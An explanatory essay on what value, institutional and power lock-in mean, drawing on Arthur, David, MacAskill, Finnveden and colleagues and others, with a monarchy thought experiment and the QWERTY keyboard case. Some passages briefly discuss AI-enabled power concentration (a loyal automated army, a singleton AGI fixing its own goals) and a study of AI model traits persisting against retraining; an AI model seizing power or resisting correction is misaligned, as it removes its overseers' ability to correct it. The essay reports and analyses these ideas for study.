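# Value lock-in, institutional lock-in and power lock-in: what the terms mean and how permanent each can be

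## Values, institutions and power as things that can be locked in

A feature of a society is locked in when it has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The feature may be what people value, the rules they live under, or who holds power over them. Philosophers and economists who write about the long-term future care about lock-in because it could leave a society unable to correct its mistakes. They often use the term for all three features, though any one of them can be locked in while the others keep changing. For example, a government may stay in power while the morals of its people change completely.

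What counts as "very long" varies considerably. An economist may mean a few decades, while the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is interested in effects that last for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation. A claim that something is locked in is therefore not very informative unless it includes a period.

### Where the word comes from

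The term "lock-in" developed in the economics of technology. W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford University, used it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a paper about products and techniques that become more beneficial as more people adopt them. His simplest illustration is an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers eventually choose it too. The drivers had no initial preference, so nobody could have predicted the side from their preferences, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it. Once everyone drives on the same side, small inducements to individual drivers would not change the outcome. Arthur used "locked-in" to describe this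 rigidity.

The island is also a case of path dependence, which means that where a process ends up depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert contrasts such processes with those whose outcome depends only on current conditions. Path dependence concerns how a society reached its present state, while lock-in concerns how likely it is to leave that state. They often occur together, but not always. If every driver on the island had preferred the right from the start, the same custom would have emerged whatever the dog did, and it would have been just as hard to change. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when its government moved the whole country to the right in one day. Early events had determined the side, and no single driver could sensibly have switched, but the state could still change it.

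Arthur used the term in the title of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which describes how an economy can get locked into a technological path, possibly an inefficient one. The term tends to be negative in that literature. A reference entry on path dependence at FindLaw, a legal information site, defines lock-in as being locked into something bad, or at least locked out of something better. The economic historian Douglass North applied path dependence to whole societies. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), he argued that most societies in history got "stuck" with rules that never grew into the impersonal, long-distance exchange on which modern wealth depends. He attributed this to culture, which filters what each generation learns from its own experience.

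Writers on the long-term future have discussed lock-in partly under other names. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could in principle keep things as they are for as long as it chose. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divided "unrecoverable dystopias" into three kinds according to who wants them. In the first, hardly anyone wants the dystopia, but the structure of society stops people from coordinating to escape it. In the second, a small group wants it and enforces it on everyone else. In the third, people mistakenly want it. Although Ord was classifying catastrophes, his three kinds come close to distinguishing whether institutions, power or values hold a dystopia in place.

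MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then gave "value lock-in" a wide readership. He compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot and which may set into something beautiful or deformed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on an academic group blog, lists the historical claim behind the image, "early plasticity, later rigidity", among the contentious parts of the book. Because glass can set well or badly, "lock-in" in this usage no longer implies that the result is worse than some alternative. It has become a neutral term for persistence, applied to values rather than to technologies such as keyboards or engines.

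### A monarchy taken apart

In a hypothetical kingdom, one family has ruled for two centuries, the crown passes by law from parent to child, and most subjects think it wrong to question the ruler. The family's rule is a fact about power, meaning who can impose decisions on others or how concentrated that ability is. The law of succession is an institution, a rule that applies whoever holds the office and whatever that person believes. The subjects' deference is a value, in the broad sense that includes goals, moral views and ideologies. Nobody has a reason to distinguish these while they all last, but three upheavals would separate them.

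| What happens | The family's rule | The hereditary crown | Deference to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general seizes the throne and founds his own dynasty | Ends | Stays | Stays |
| Parliament abolishes the crown, and the family rules on as presidents | Stays | Ends | Stays |
| The crown and the family both go, and the new head of government inherits the old obedience | Ends | Ends | Stays |

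Suppose someone had said before the upheavals that "the monarchy is locked in". They could have meant that the family would stay in power or that the crown would survive. Under the general, the first claim is false and the second is true. When the family moves to the presidential palace, it has power without the crown, so the first claim is true and the second is false. After the last upheaval both are false, yet a visitor might find daily life much as it was, with newspapers that never criticise the leader and officials who wait to hear what he wants.

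Values, institutions and power have changed separately in real monarchies. When the British crown passed from the house of Stuart to the house of Hanover in 1714, the dynasty changed but the monarchy remained. England had earlier shown a combination missing from the table, when the official religion changed between the reigns of two half-sisters, Mary I and Elizabeth I, while the monarchy and the ruling family stayed the same. MacAskill recalls, in a passage from his book that he reprints in the Forethought essay, that Mary had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and that a few years later Elizabeth outlawed the Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services.

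The upheavals also take different kinds of effort. Removing a ruling family may take a regiment. Abolishing the monarchy takes a new law and enough people willing to treat it as law. Deference can't be abolished by decree, and it may well outlast everyone who took part in the revolution.

### Whose values, which rules, what kind of power

The Tudor case shows that "values" is ambiguous. Elizabeth could reverse the values written into law within a few years, but ordinary people's beliefs can hardly have changed that fast, and many must have obeyed both queens while agreeing with at most one. So "the values of a society" may mean the values of those in power, those of the population, or those expressed in its laws and sacred texts, and each of these can persist without the others. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a short reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement,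 refers to the values that determine the long-term future, whoever holds them, and so doesn't choose among these meanings. In practice, this means the values of the powerful, since a belief that guides nobody with influence determines very little.

How lock-in works still depends on whether the population shares the rulers' values. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with very advanced technology is much more likely to design its subjects to endorse it than to rule people who secretly dislike it. It would then have no need to watch them. He observes that people imagining a dystopia usually think of *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which much of the populace secretly dislikes the regime. Both kinds of regime fix the rulers' values, but one that designs its subjects to endorse it also fixes theirs and doesn't have to keep paying for informers and police.

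Texts can preserve values for a long time, but they are an unreliable guide to the values people hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that religious practices and political institutions survive for centuries partly because people can store and copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But people can reinterpret a text without changing its wording, so a congregation that recites the same verse for a thousand years may come to mean something different by it.

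The word "institutions" covers both rules and bodies of people. North separated the two, defining institutions as the rules of the game and organisations, such as parties, firms and churches, as the players. Geoffrey Hodgson, an institutional economist, defines institutions in *What Are Institutions?* (2006) as systems of established and prevalent social rules, and he counts organisations among them because a firm or a state is itself a system of rules. North's distinction is more useful for questions of lock-in, because an organisation can survive the abolition of the rule it served. When the royal family in the example becomes a presidential family, its household of advisers, guards and treasurers may carry on as a political party with almost the same staff.

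Hodgson better explains what a rule needs in order to persist. In his example, the British monarchy still exists when the royal family is asleep and no ceremony is taking place, because the royal powers remain even when nobody is using them. An institution is therefore distinct from the behaviour it produces. Yet he adds that such powers may lapse if nobody exercises them often enough, and that a law everyone ignores is not a rule in his sense, so an unrepealed statute is weak evidence of institutional lock-in. A rule can, however, survive the replacement of every person and object it governs. Puffert gives a parallel in the width between railway rails. None of the original track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the width of that time is now standard on more than half of the world's routes, partly because each new piece has to fit the old pieces around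 it.

The border between institutions and values is also blurred. North counts norms of behaviour as institutions because they constrain people informally, and by that standard deference to a ruler might be an institution. He distinguishes institutions, which are external to the mind, from mental models, which are internal to it. Hodgson doubts that the distinction is so clean. He argues that rules work only because people have formed habits around them, and that those habits go on to shape what people want, so an institution exists both outside any one person and in everyone's mind. A rough test is still possible. If subjects would go on deferring when nobody could punish or shame them for stopping, they hold a value and are not just following a rule. Hodgson's argument also implies that a rule enforced for long enough can turn into a value, so locking in an institution may lock in a value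 too.

The term "power lock-in" is ambiguous even in a simple case, such as when a general ends a family's rule and one man still commands the country. The lock-in has failed if the term means that the same people keep ruling, but it has held if the term means that power stays as concentrated as before. The opposite also occurs, when a family keeps its palace and titles for generations while ministers come to make the decisions.

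Until now, death has kept the two senses apart, because a dictator's position can outlast him but someone else must then fill it. MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values and power structures. He imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind into the Politburo, the police and the army. In such a regime, both the person and the concentration of power would persist.

MacAskill cares much more about whether certain values persist than about whether a particular individual or regime does, presumably because a successor with the same aims would pursue similar policies. He also grants that a world dictator might later cede power or reconsider what to do with it, so locking in power would not by itself lock in values. It would, however, give the ruler an opportunity to lock them in. MacAskill and Moorhouse list power-concentrating mechanisms and value lock-in mechanisms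 under separate headings, but note that some developments belong under both. Dictators today depend on a coalition of supporters who can desert them. A ruler with a loyal automated army would need far fewer supporters, which would make it easier to take power and to keep the same policy afterwards.

Values could also settle with nobody in charge. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, many competitors struggle in a stable environment until the "fittest" values become the most common. The objection is a good one because the remedies conflict. A central authority strong enough to restrain competition could itself become the power that takes over. Hanson also doubts that long life does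 much to keep values stable, since firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal and their values often change greatly.

### Ways of being permanent

Any of these features can be more or less firmly fixed, and in more than one respect. Lock-in is soft when change is possible but would take more resources or coordination than anyone is likely to manage, as on Arthur's island while the drivers have no government. It is hard when no actor inside the system could make the change even with all the resources it has, as it would be for subjects facing an army of machines that obey only the king.

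Local lock-in affects one territory or group while others remain outside it. A king may silence every critic at home, but neighbouring countries could still invade or just show his subjects another way to live. Global lock-in covers everyone, so there are no outsiders who could disrupt it.

A feature is permanent in principle when the rules or physical limits under consideration leave no way to change it. It is permanent in practice when there may be ways to change it but almost certainly nobody will use them. For example, a constitution that forbids amending its clause on the crown makes the monarchy permanent in principle under the law, but an uprising could still end it quickly. A monarchy that parliament could abolish by simple majority is permanent in practice if no party would consider proposing abolition, and this kind of permanence is more dependable.

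Lock-in can be static or dynamic. In static lock-in, the feature and the things it governs both stay the same, as when a court repeats a ceremony word for word in every reign. In dynamic lock-in, a goal or pattern stays fixed while the things it governs keep changing. MacAskill's example is an economy confined to cycles of boom and bust, where prices, jobs and fortunes change constantly but the cycle does not end.

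## Rival definitions of lock-in

Cases like an endless cycle of boom and bust make lock-in hard to define, and writers have offered four main definitions. Three of them count a society as locked in if nobody can change it, if it stays the same for a long time, or if some event has ruled out most of the futures it once had. MacAskill defines lock-in as only a large amount of predictable path dependence. All four definitions cover a society policed by indestructible machines that nobody can switch off. They differ on whether lock-in includes ancient walls, human extinction, and rulers who could change course but never do.

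### Change that is almost impossible

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), quote Ord's definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". This is close to the ordinary meaning of "locked in".

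MacAskill objects in his Forethought essay that powerful actors may keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely, even though they could change their views and alter it. He regards these as some of the central cases that the term "lock-in" should cover. For example, a king might be able to abolish the monarchy by signing a paper but have no wish to, and bring up heirs who have no wish to either. If this continued for ten thousand years, it would be strange to deny that the monarchy was locked in just because any of them could have abolished it.

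Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on whose abilities count. Change may be impossible for the subjects even if it is easy for the king. Finnveden and colleagues add that it is often hard to say what options an actor has, especially when someone created it to dislike certain changes. A machine built to hate opening a gate may have the key and an arm that can turn it. Whether it "can" open the gate depends on whether its options include everything it is physically able to do or only what it could bring itself to do.

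Groups raise the same difficulty. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation of Arthur's to people who hand their work over to AI. The benefit to each person is

U = P(n)/C + rn

where n is the number of people delegating, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is what each person gains from every other person doing the same. Quality falls as n rises, because errors go undetected and people lose the ability to check the work.

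Invented figures show how this could trap people. A hundred people arrive one after another at a new kind of work. Delegating takes an effort of 0.5 and gives a quality of 0.9 at first, falling steadily to 0.6 when all hundred delegate. Working by hand takes an effort of 0.6 and always gives a quality of 0.9. If r is 0.01 for both methods, the first arrival gets about 1.8 from delegating and 1.5 from working by hand, so she delegates, and so does everyone after her. Once all hundred delegate, each gets 2.2. If one person then switched to working by hand, she would get about 1.5, but if all hundred switched together, each would get 2.5. So whether change is "almost impossible" depends on whether the hundred people count as one actor, which depends on whether they have any way to act together.

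Recent writers differ widely on how hard a choice must be to reverse before it counts as locked in. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate about existential risk from AI, applies "lock-in" to the processes that make choices difficult to reverse once established, a much weaker condition than near-impossibility. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, is stricter. It distinguishes path dependency, where a past decision may make one option more expensive than another, from lock-in, where a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. Yet it also calls regulators' narrow focus on the direct environmental effects of AI "governance lock-in". Regulators could presumably widen that focus by writing new rules, so this example seems to be path dependency by the study's own standard.

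Defining lock-in as inability leaves out too much, but inability is still useful for separating hard lock-in from soft. Knowing which kind they face helps a reformer decide whether to look for more allies or for a power that nobody in the system has.

### Staying the same for a long time

A second approach defines lock-in only by how long a feature lasts, regardless of what anyone could do. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, defines lock-in as a feature of the world, typically a negative element of human culture, becoming stable for centuries, millennia or longer. His earlier, fuller definition included error bounds, so that a feature is locked in if it stays within stated limits between two dates that are very far apart. His example is the Great Wall of China, which he counts as stable for about 2,600 years even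 though some of its bricks have moved.

The king with the unused pen now counts as a case of lock-in, and a historian could check this without guessing at his options. But many things that nobody worries about also count, including the Wall and the seven-day week. Finnveden and colleagues exclude most of these by restricting the term to features of the long-term future that are at least somewhat important. That seems reasonable, although people will disagree about what is important.

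A harder problem is deciding what the feature is. Most of the Wall that tourists visit dates from the Ming dynasty, which ruled from 1368 to 1644, and much of the older packed earth has worn away. As a structure, it is mostly well under a thousand years old. As a defended frontier, it was much older, but it lost its purpose in the seventeenth century, when the Qing dynasty took control of the land on both sides. As a landmark, it is still there. Error bounds don't help to choose between these descriptions, because someone must decide what the feature is before limiting how much it may vary. The same problem arises with values, since a country may prize "liberty" for 250 years while repeatedly changing its view of who is entitled to it.

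MacAskill makes a similar complaint in the Forethought essay. A standard for persistence can be too loose and include cases that are not lock-in, or too strict and exclude cases such as the economy trapped in boom and bust. One could include that economy by counting the cycle itself as the persisting feature. But constant change could then count as a persisting feature too, so a society that never settled down would also be locked in.

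How long lock-in must last varies widely here too. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key facts about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", which includes changes over decades, centuries or millennia. A religion that dominates a country for two thousand years and then fades therefore counts as locked in under the definition in *Here Are The Pathways*, but as an example of dynamism under Karnofsky's.

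How long something has lasted is also weak evidence of how firmly it is fixed, since it may have lasted only because nobody tried to change it. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025), which concerns the traits of AI models rather than societies, addresses this by requiring "measurable persistence" when researchers disturb the model in standard ways, such as rewording instructions, asking it to play a different role or retraining it slightly. One sign of lock-in is that reversing what the model refuses or approves takes a large change to its internal parameters, or makes it lose some of its abilities. Nobody can run such tests on a country, but political upheaval sometimes provides similar evidence. A law that has survived several revolutions is probably more secure than one that has lasted for centuries without being challenged.

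The persistence definition works best when it refers to the future. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature "very stable" if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, and they reserve the term "lock-in" for something else. Their "very stable" is close to the everyday sense of "locked in", and it can be applied to any value, rule or ruler once someone has specified the feature and the period.

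### A narrower set of futures

Riedel (2021) had earlier used a much narrower definition in *Value lock-in notes*. He considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could permanently fix its own goals. He defined values as locked in when an AGI is a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, and its values don't change. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that began on Earth. This definition is clear, but it makes one possible cause of lock-in, a singleton AGI, part of the meaning, so it excludes a world in which many human governments all hold the same creed for a million years.

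The definition that he later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman needs neither the machine nor the single ruler. In Forethought's paper, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, because far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

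They apply this to "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is, but it doesn't have to be permanent. For example, they would count values that stayed fixed for a billion years and then changed when humanity's descendants met aliens.

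The two definitions are not entirely consistent about when lock-in begins. Under the general definition, an event can lock in a value that nobody holds yet, as long as it settles which value will eventually win. Under the specific definition, global value lock-in begins only when all powerful actors already hold values from the smaller set. If a conquest guaranteed that a religion would triumph three centuries later, lock-in would begin with the conquest under the general definition and three centuries later under the specific one.

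The definition also needs to specify whose uncertainty counts. If it were ours, a historian could lock in the future just by discovering something about it. Finnveden and colleagues instead use the probabilities that a "hyper-informed observer" would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Even this observer would treat some processes as random, such as the weather and the exact DNA of future people. They can then say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that we think there is a 50% chance that the observer would give it a very high chance of lasting, not that the observer would give it a 50% chance of lasting.

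Nobody can consult the observer, and the date of lock-in depends on what the observer can foresee. Suppose an election decides a country's future for good. If rain on polling day swings the result, the future becomes locked in that day. If the result follows from the candidates' characters, the observer may have known it years earlier, in which case the lock-in had happened by then. Historians who agree on every event could still date the lock-in differently.

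Even so, the definition covers the cases that its rivals handle badly. The king who never signs counts because the observer can predict that he won't, and the endless business cycle counts without anyone having to decide which part of it persists. Outcomes that nobody chose also count. Karnofsky describes a future in which military competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings. He distinguishes this from "full discretionary lock-in", where a government or coalition fixes whatever it likes, but both greatly narrow the range of futures. Finnveden and colleagues describe a case with no central power, in which many independent groups set off into space in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Their cultures might then diverge without limit, while the absence of a common government is locked in.

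They also count human extinction as a lock-in event. This makes sense if the question is how much of the future is still open, but it is odd if the question is whether a society is stuck, since no society would be left. Extinction may also leave open whether there is a civilisation here later. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

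The other weakness is that "notable", "significantly" and "non-trivial" have no exact meaning, so there is no sharp threshold. Lock-in may also happen gradually, with no clear starting moment. MacAskill describes a world government that very probably stays in power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to lock-in depends on how the risk changes from stage to stage. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. In that case the observer would consider it likely to last from the beginning, even though to everyone else it would look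 like any other new government.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution might become stable gradually, with no sharp point of lock-in. They also accept that their definition applies equally to a rash decision and to a view people settled on after long reflection.

### Persistent path dependence

MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he thinks it shows why the term is awkward. If no clear line separates a significant reduction in uncertainty from an insignificant one, then lock-in is "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence", which he would rather discuss directly. In the Forethought essay, he calls an effect "persistent path-dependence" if it could easily not have occurred, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how valuable we should expect the far future to be.

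He is answering people who think that the effects of our actions, except for extinction, "wash out" over long periods. He imagines that someone builds superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend, and that either the United States or China then comes to dominate the world. Whichever country wins, its system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries. But if the winner's identity still affects how good the distant future is likely to be, the effect hasn't washed out, so he doesn't need to show that anything stays fixed.

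This approach treats lock-in as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, in expectation, and someone can dispute that figure without first agreeing on what counts as locked in. The approach also suits some newer uses of the term. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) formally models how people's values respond to AI systems and to one another. It treats value lock-in partly as users getting stuck in a state that serves them badly, and partly as a slowdown in the evolution of the wider society's norms, which is a matter of degree.

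However, MacAskill's concept excludes some things that most people would call locked in. Suppose every advanced civilisation was bound to end up under the same kind of dictatorship. The dictatorship would be permanent, but it wouldn't be path dependent, because no early event could have led anywhere else. It would also fail the test of narrowed uncertainty, since the observer was never uncertain. The condition about value causes a similar problem. Whether a dynasty can be removed is a question about power, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether the alternative dynasty would have governed better.

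*Here Are The Pathways* says that its own definition is vague and that MacAskill's term, "persistent path-dependence", may be more precise, but it keeps "lock-in" because the word is short and gets the point across. A better reason to keep it is that some questions need the forward-looking version of persistence. "Persistent path-dependence" helps in deciding which events matter most for the long-term future, but someone who wants to know whether a particular law will outlast a particular ruling family needs a separate probability that each will persist.

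### Ten outcomes reduced to two

To see how the definitions differ, suppose ten religions compete in a country, and the hyper-informed observer gives each a 10% chance of being the dominant one in a thousand years. After a war, the observer gives two of them a 45% chance each and the other eight 1.25% each.

| Definition | What follows from the numbers alone | Further facts needed |
|---|---|---|
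| Inability | Nothing | Who could still establish one of the eight, and by what means |
| Persistence | Neither leading religion is locked in | Which religion is dominant now, and what happens in the years between |
| Narrowed uncertainty | The outcome is locked in if 1.25% is a trivial probability | Where the threshold lies |
| Persistent path dependence | The war had a large effect on which religion wins | Whether the war could easily have gone differently, how long its effects last, and how good each outcome would be |

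The numbers alone don't settle whether this case counts as lock-in under the inability definition, because they could have very different causes. The war may have killed nearly everyone who knew the rites of the eight minor religions, or the victors may be free to convert to any of them but have no interest.

The figures describe only one date, so they don't show whether either religion would persist. One of the two leading religions might take over next year and never lose its position, or the two might replace each other every generation, so that each has a 45% chance of being dominant in any given year. In the second case neither religion persists, although it may be true for most of the thousand years that one of the two is dominant.

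If lock-in means narrowed uncertainty, whether the war caused it depends on the threshold for a non-trivial probability. If any probability above 1% is non-trivial, all ten outcomes are still possible and the war locked in nothing. If the threshold is 5%, only two are left. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, falls from 3.32 bits to 1.67, about the same as going from ten equally likely outcomes to three. Entropy measures the reduction but doesn't show whether it is large enough to count as lock-in.

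MacAskill's third condition can give a different answer from all of these. Suppose the outcomes are worth from 1 to 10 points, so that the expected value before the war is 5.5. If the two leading religions are worth 9 and 10, the expected value rises to 9, so the war has clearly changed the country's prospects. If they are worth 1 and 10, the expected value is still 5.5, even though the war has removed most of the uncertainty about which religion will win. The variance in value has more than doubled, from 8.25 to 18.75, so whatever decides between the two leading religions will matter much more than the war did.

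## The typewriter keyboard and the cost of reversal

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in in economics. It is a convention, and so a kind of institution, and its survival has little to do with values or power. Few people feel strongly about the layout, nobody rules through it, and anyone may use a different one. Yet it has outlasted the kind of machine it first appeared on by more than a century. This makes it a case of soft lock-in, and its reversal cost is the resources and coordination it would take to undo it.

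### How one layout became standard

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal bars swung up and struck the paper from underneath. If a bar stuck, every later keystroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist couldn't see this without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row. Salesmen could then impress customers by quickly typing the brand name, "TYPE WRITER", from that row alone.

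QWERTY's position was still insecure at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had, by David's estimate, little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs avoided the jamming problem, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, has all the letters needed to type over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

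David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its pioneers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter was now worth much more to an office that could hire someone who knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which gave other offices more reason to buy the same machines. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

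David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". To show that it was wrong, he cited the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, a typist who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost within ten days of full-time work.

### Arthur's model with numbers

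Arthur's model shows how this can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. One at a time, in random order, people's old equipment wears out, and each person must immediately choose A or B and then keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both groups also benefit more from a technology the more people have already adopted it, perhaps because experience has improved it.

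Take someone who prefers B. Let a and b be what A and B are worth to her before anyone has adopted them, s the benefit from each earlier adopter, and nA and nB the numbers who have already chosen each. She will choose A if

a + s·nA > b + s·nB

which is the same as

nA − nB > (b − a)/s

The right-hand side is the strength of her preference divided by the benefit per adopter. If her preference is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, the result is 4, so a lead of four exactly offsets her preference. Once A leads by five, its popularity is worth 2.5 and she chooses A. People who naturally prefer A already choose it, so from then on everyone does, and the lead can only grow.

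Until that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If people follow their own taste when the two options are tied, and the preferences on each side are equally strong, it takes 25 arrivals on average for one technology to get five ahead. If the first person prefers A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, and a lead of four raises it to 90%. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

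The result depends on popularity making a technology more attractive. If popularity made no difference, each technology's market share would tend towards a half. If popularity made a technology less attractive, as with hydroelectric power once builders have used the best dam sites, people would turn to whichever option was behind.

Now suppose a government wants B to win. It pays each newcomer just enough to choose B, and continues until B leads by five and newcomers choose it without payment.

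| A's lead when payments begin | First payment if the newcomer prefers B | First payment if the newcomer prefers A | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 48 | 52 | 2,529 |
| 1,000 | 498 | 502 | 250,254 |

The payment to each person rises in line with the lead, but a larger lead also means paying more people, so the total rises roughly with the square of the lead. A subsidy of 5 per person would decide the contest at the start but would achieve nothing once A was 100 ahead. Arthur therefore advises governments that have a clear favourite to support it at the start. But that is also when people know least about which technology will turn out better.

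These figures overstate the cost when the benefit of a technology's popularity stops growing. The thousandth office with a QWERTY machine probably improved a typist's job prospects less than the tenth did. Arthur accepts that if the benefits level off, two technologies may be able to share a market, and the subsidy needed would then level off too.

### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. They later described their search for the Navy study in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine. They found a copy with the organisation Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, after several national libraries could not produce one.

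In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who had further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself as a naval officer.

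A second government test used more comparable groups. In the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), ten QWERTY typists retrained on Dvorak's layout while ten others received identical instruction on the standard one. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that QWERTY was at least as efficient as Dvorak, and possibly more so. Twenty typists are too few to settle the question. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak faster, but only by about 2% to 6%.

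The encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the retrained typists in the 1956 test needed about 100 hours to recover their old speed. If those hours produce no useful work and the eventual gain is 5%, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing to break even. That is roughly a year for a full-time typist in 1956, and eight years for someone who types an hour each working day. Many people could reasonably refuse to switch even if every keyboard offered both layouts.

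Most computers now offer both QWERTY and Dvorak. David noted that the Apple IIc already had a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak, but he doubted that people would use it much. Converting a machine now costs almost nothing, yet QWERTY is still the standard. People must stay with it mainly because Dvorak takes effort to learn, switching makes other people's keyboards inconvenient to use, and the gain is small.

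This dispute is about whether QWERTY is inferior, which is a separate question from whether it is path dependent. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to examine the layout's origins, and found strong support for David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped its development. Liebowitz and Margolis could accept this finding and still deny that the market had failed.

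### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) makes this distinction explicit by dividing path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, the outcome is worse and the error is "remediable", because people have, or had when they chose, a feasible way to reach something better and did not take it.

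They find no convincing case of the third degree, and argue that writers who claim it have established only the first, which is common. David's ten-day figure is a claim of the third degree, since it implies that employers were ignoring an enormous profit. If Dvorak's advantage is real but small, and became known only after millions of people had learned QWERTY, the case is of the second degree. If the layouts are about equally good, it is of the first.

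All three degrees can involve lock-in. A harmless convention can be just as hard to change as a harmful one, so showing that QWERTY is a good layout doesn't prove that switching would be easy, though it does remove most of the reason to switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute Arthur's assumptions. In his model, nobody owns a technology, plans ahead or can wait. In real markets, the owner of a better technology can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later, just as a landowner may offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district. They use Arthur's own numerical example, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people have adopted it. If everyone knows this and expects many adopters, they can all choose B from the start.

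Foresight makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each person expects the others to choose A, choosing A is still sensible. Arthur's 1989 paper adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely. The argument about ownership is stronger, although Dvorak had a patent and still failed. His keyboard's advantage may have been too small to be worth financing, or he may have lacked the money on a professor's salary.

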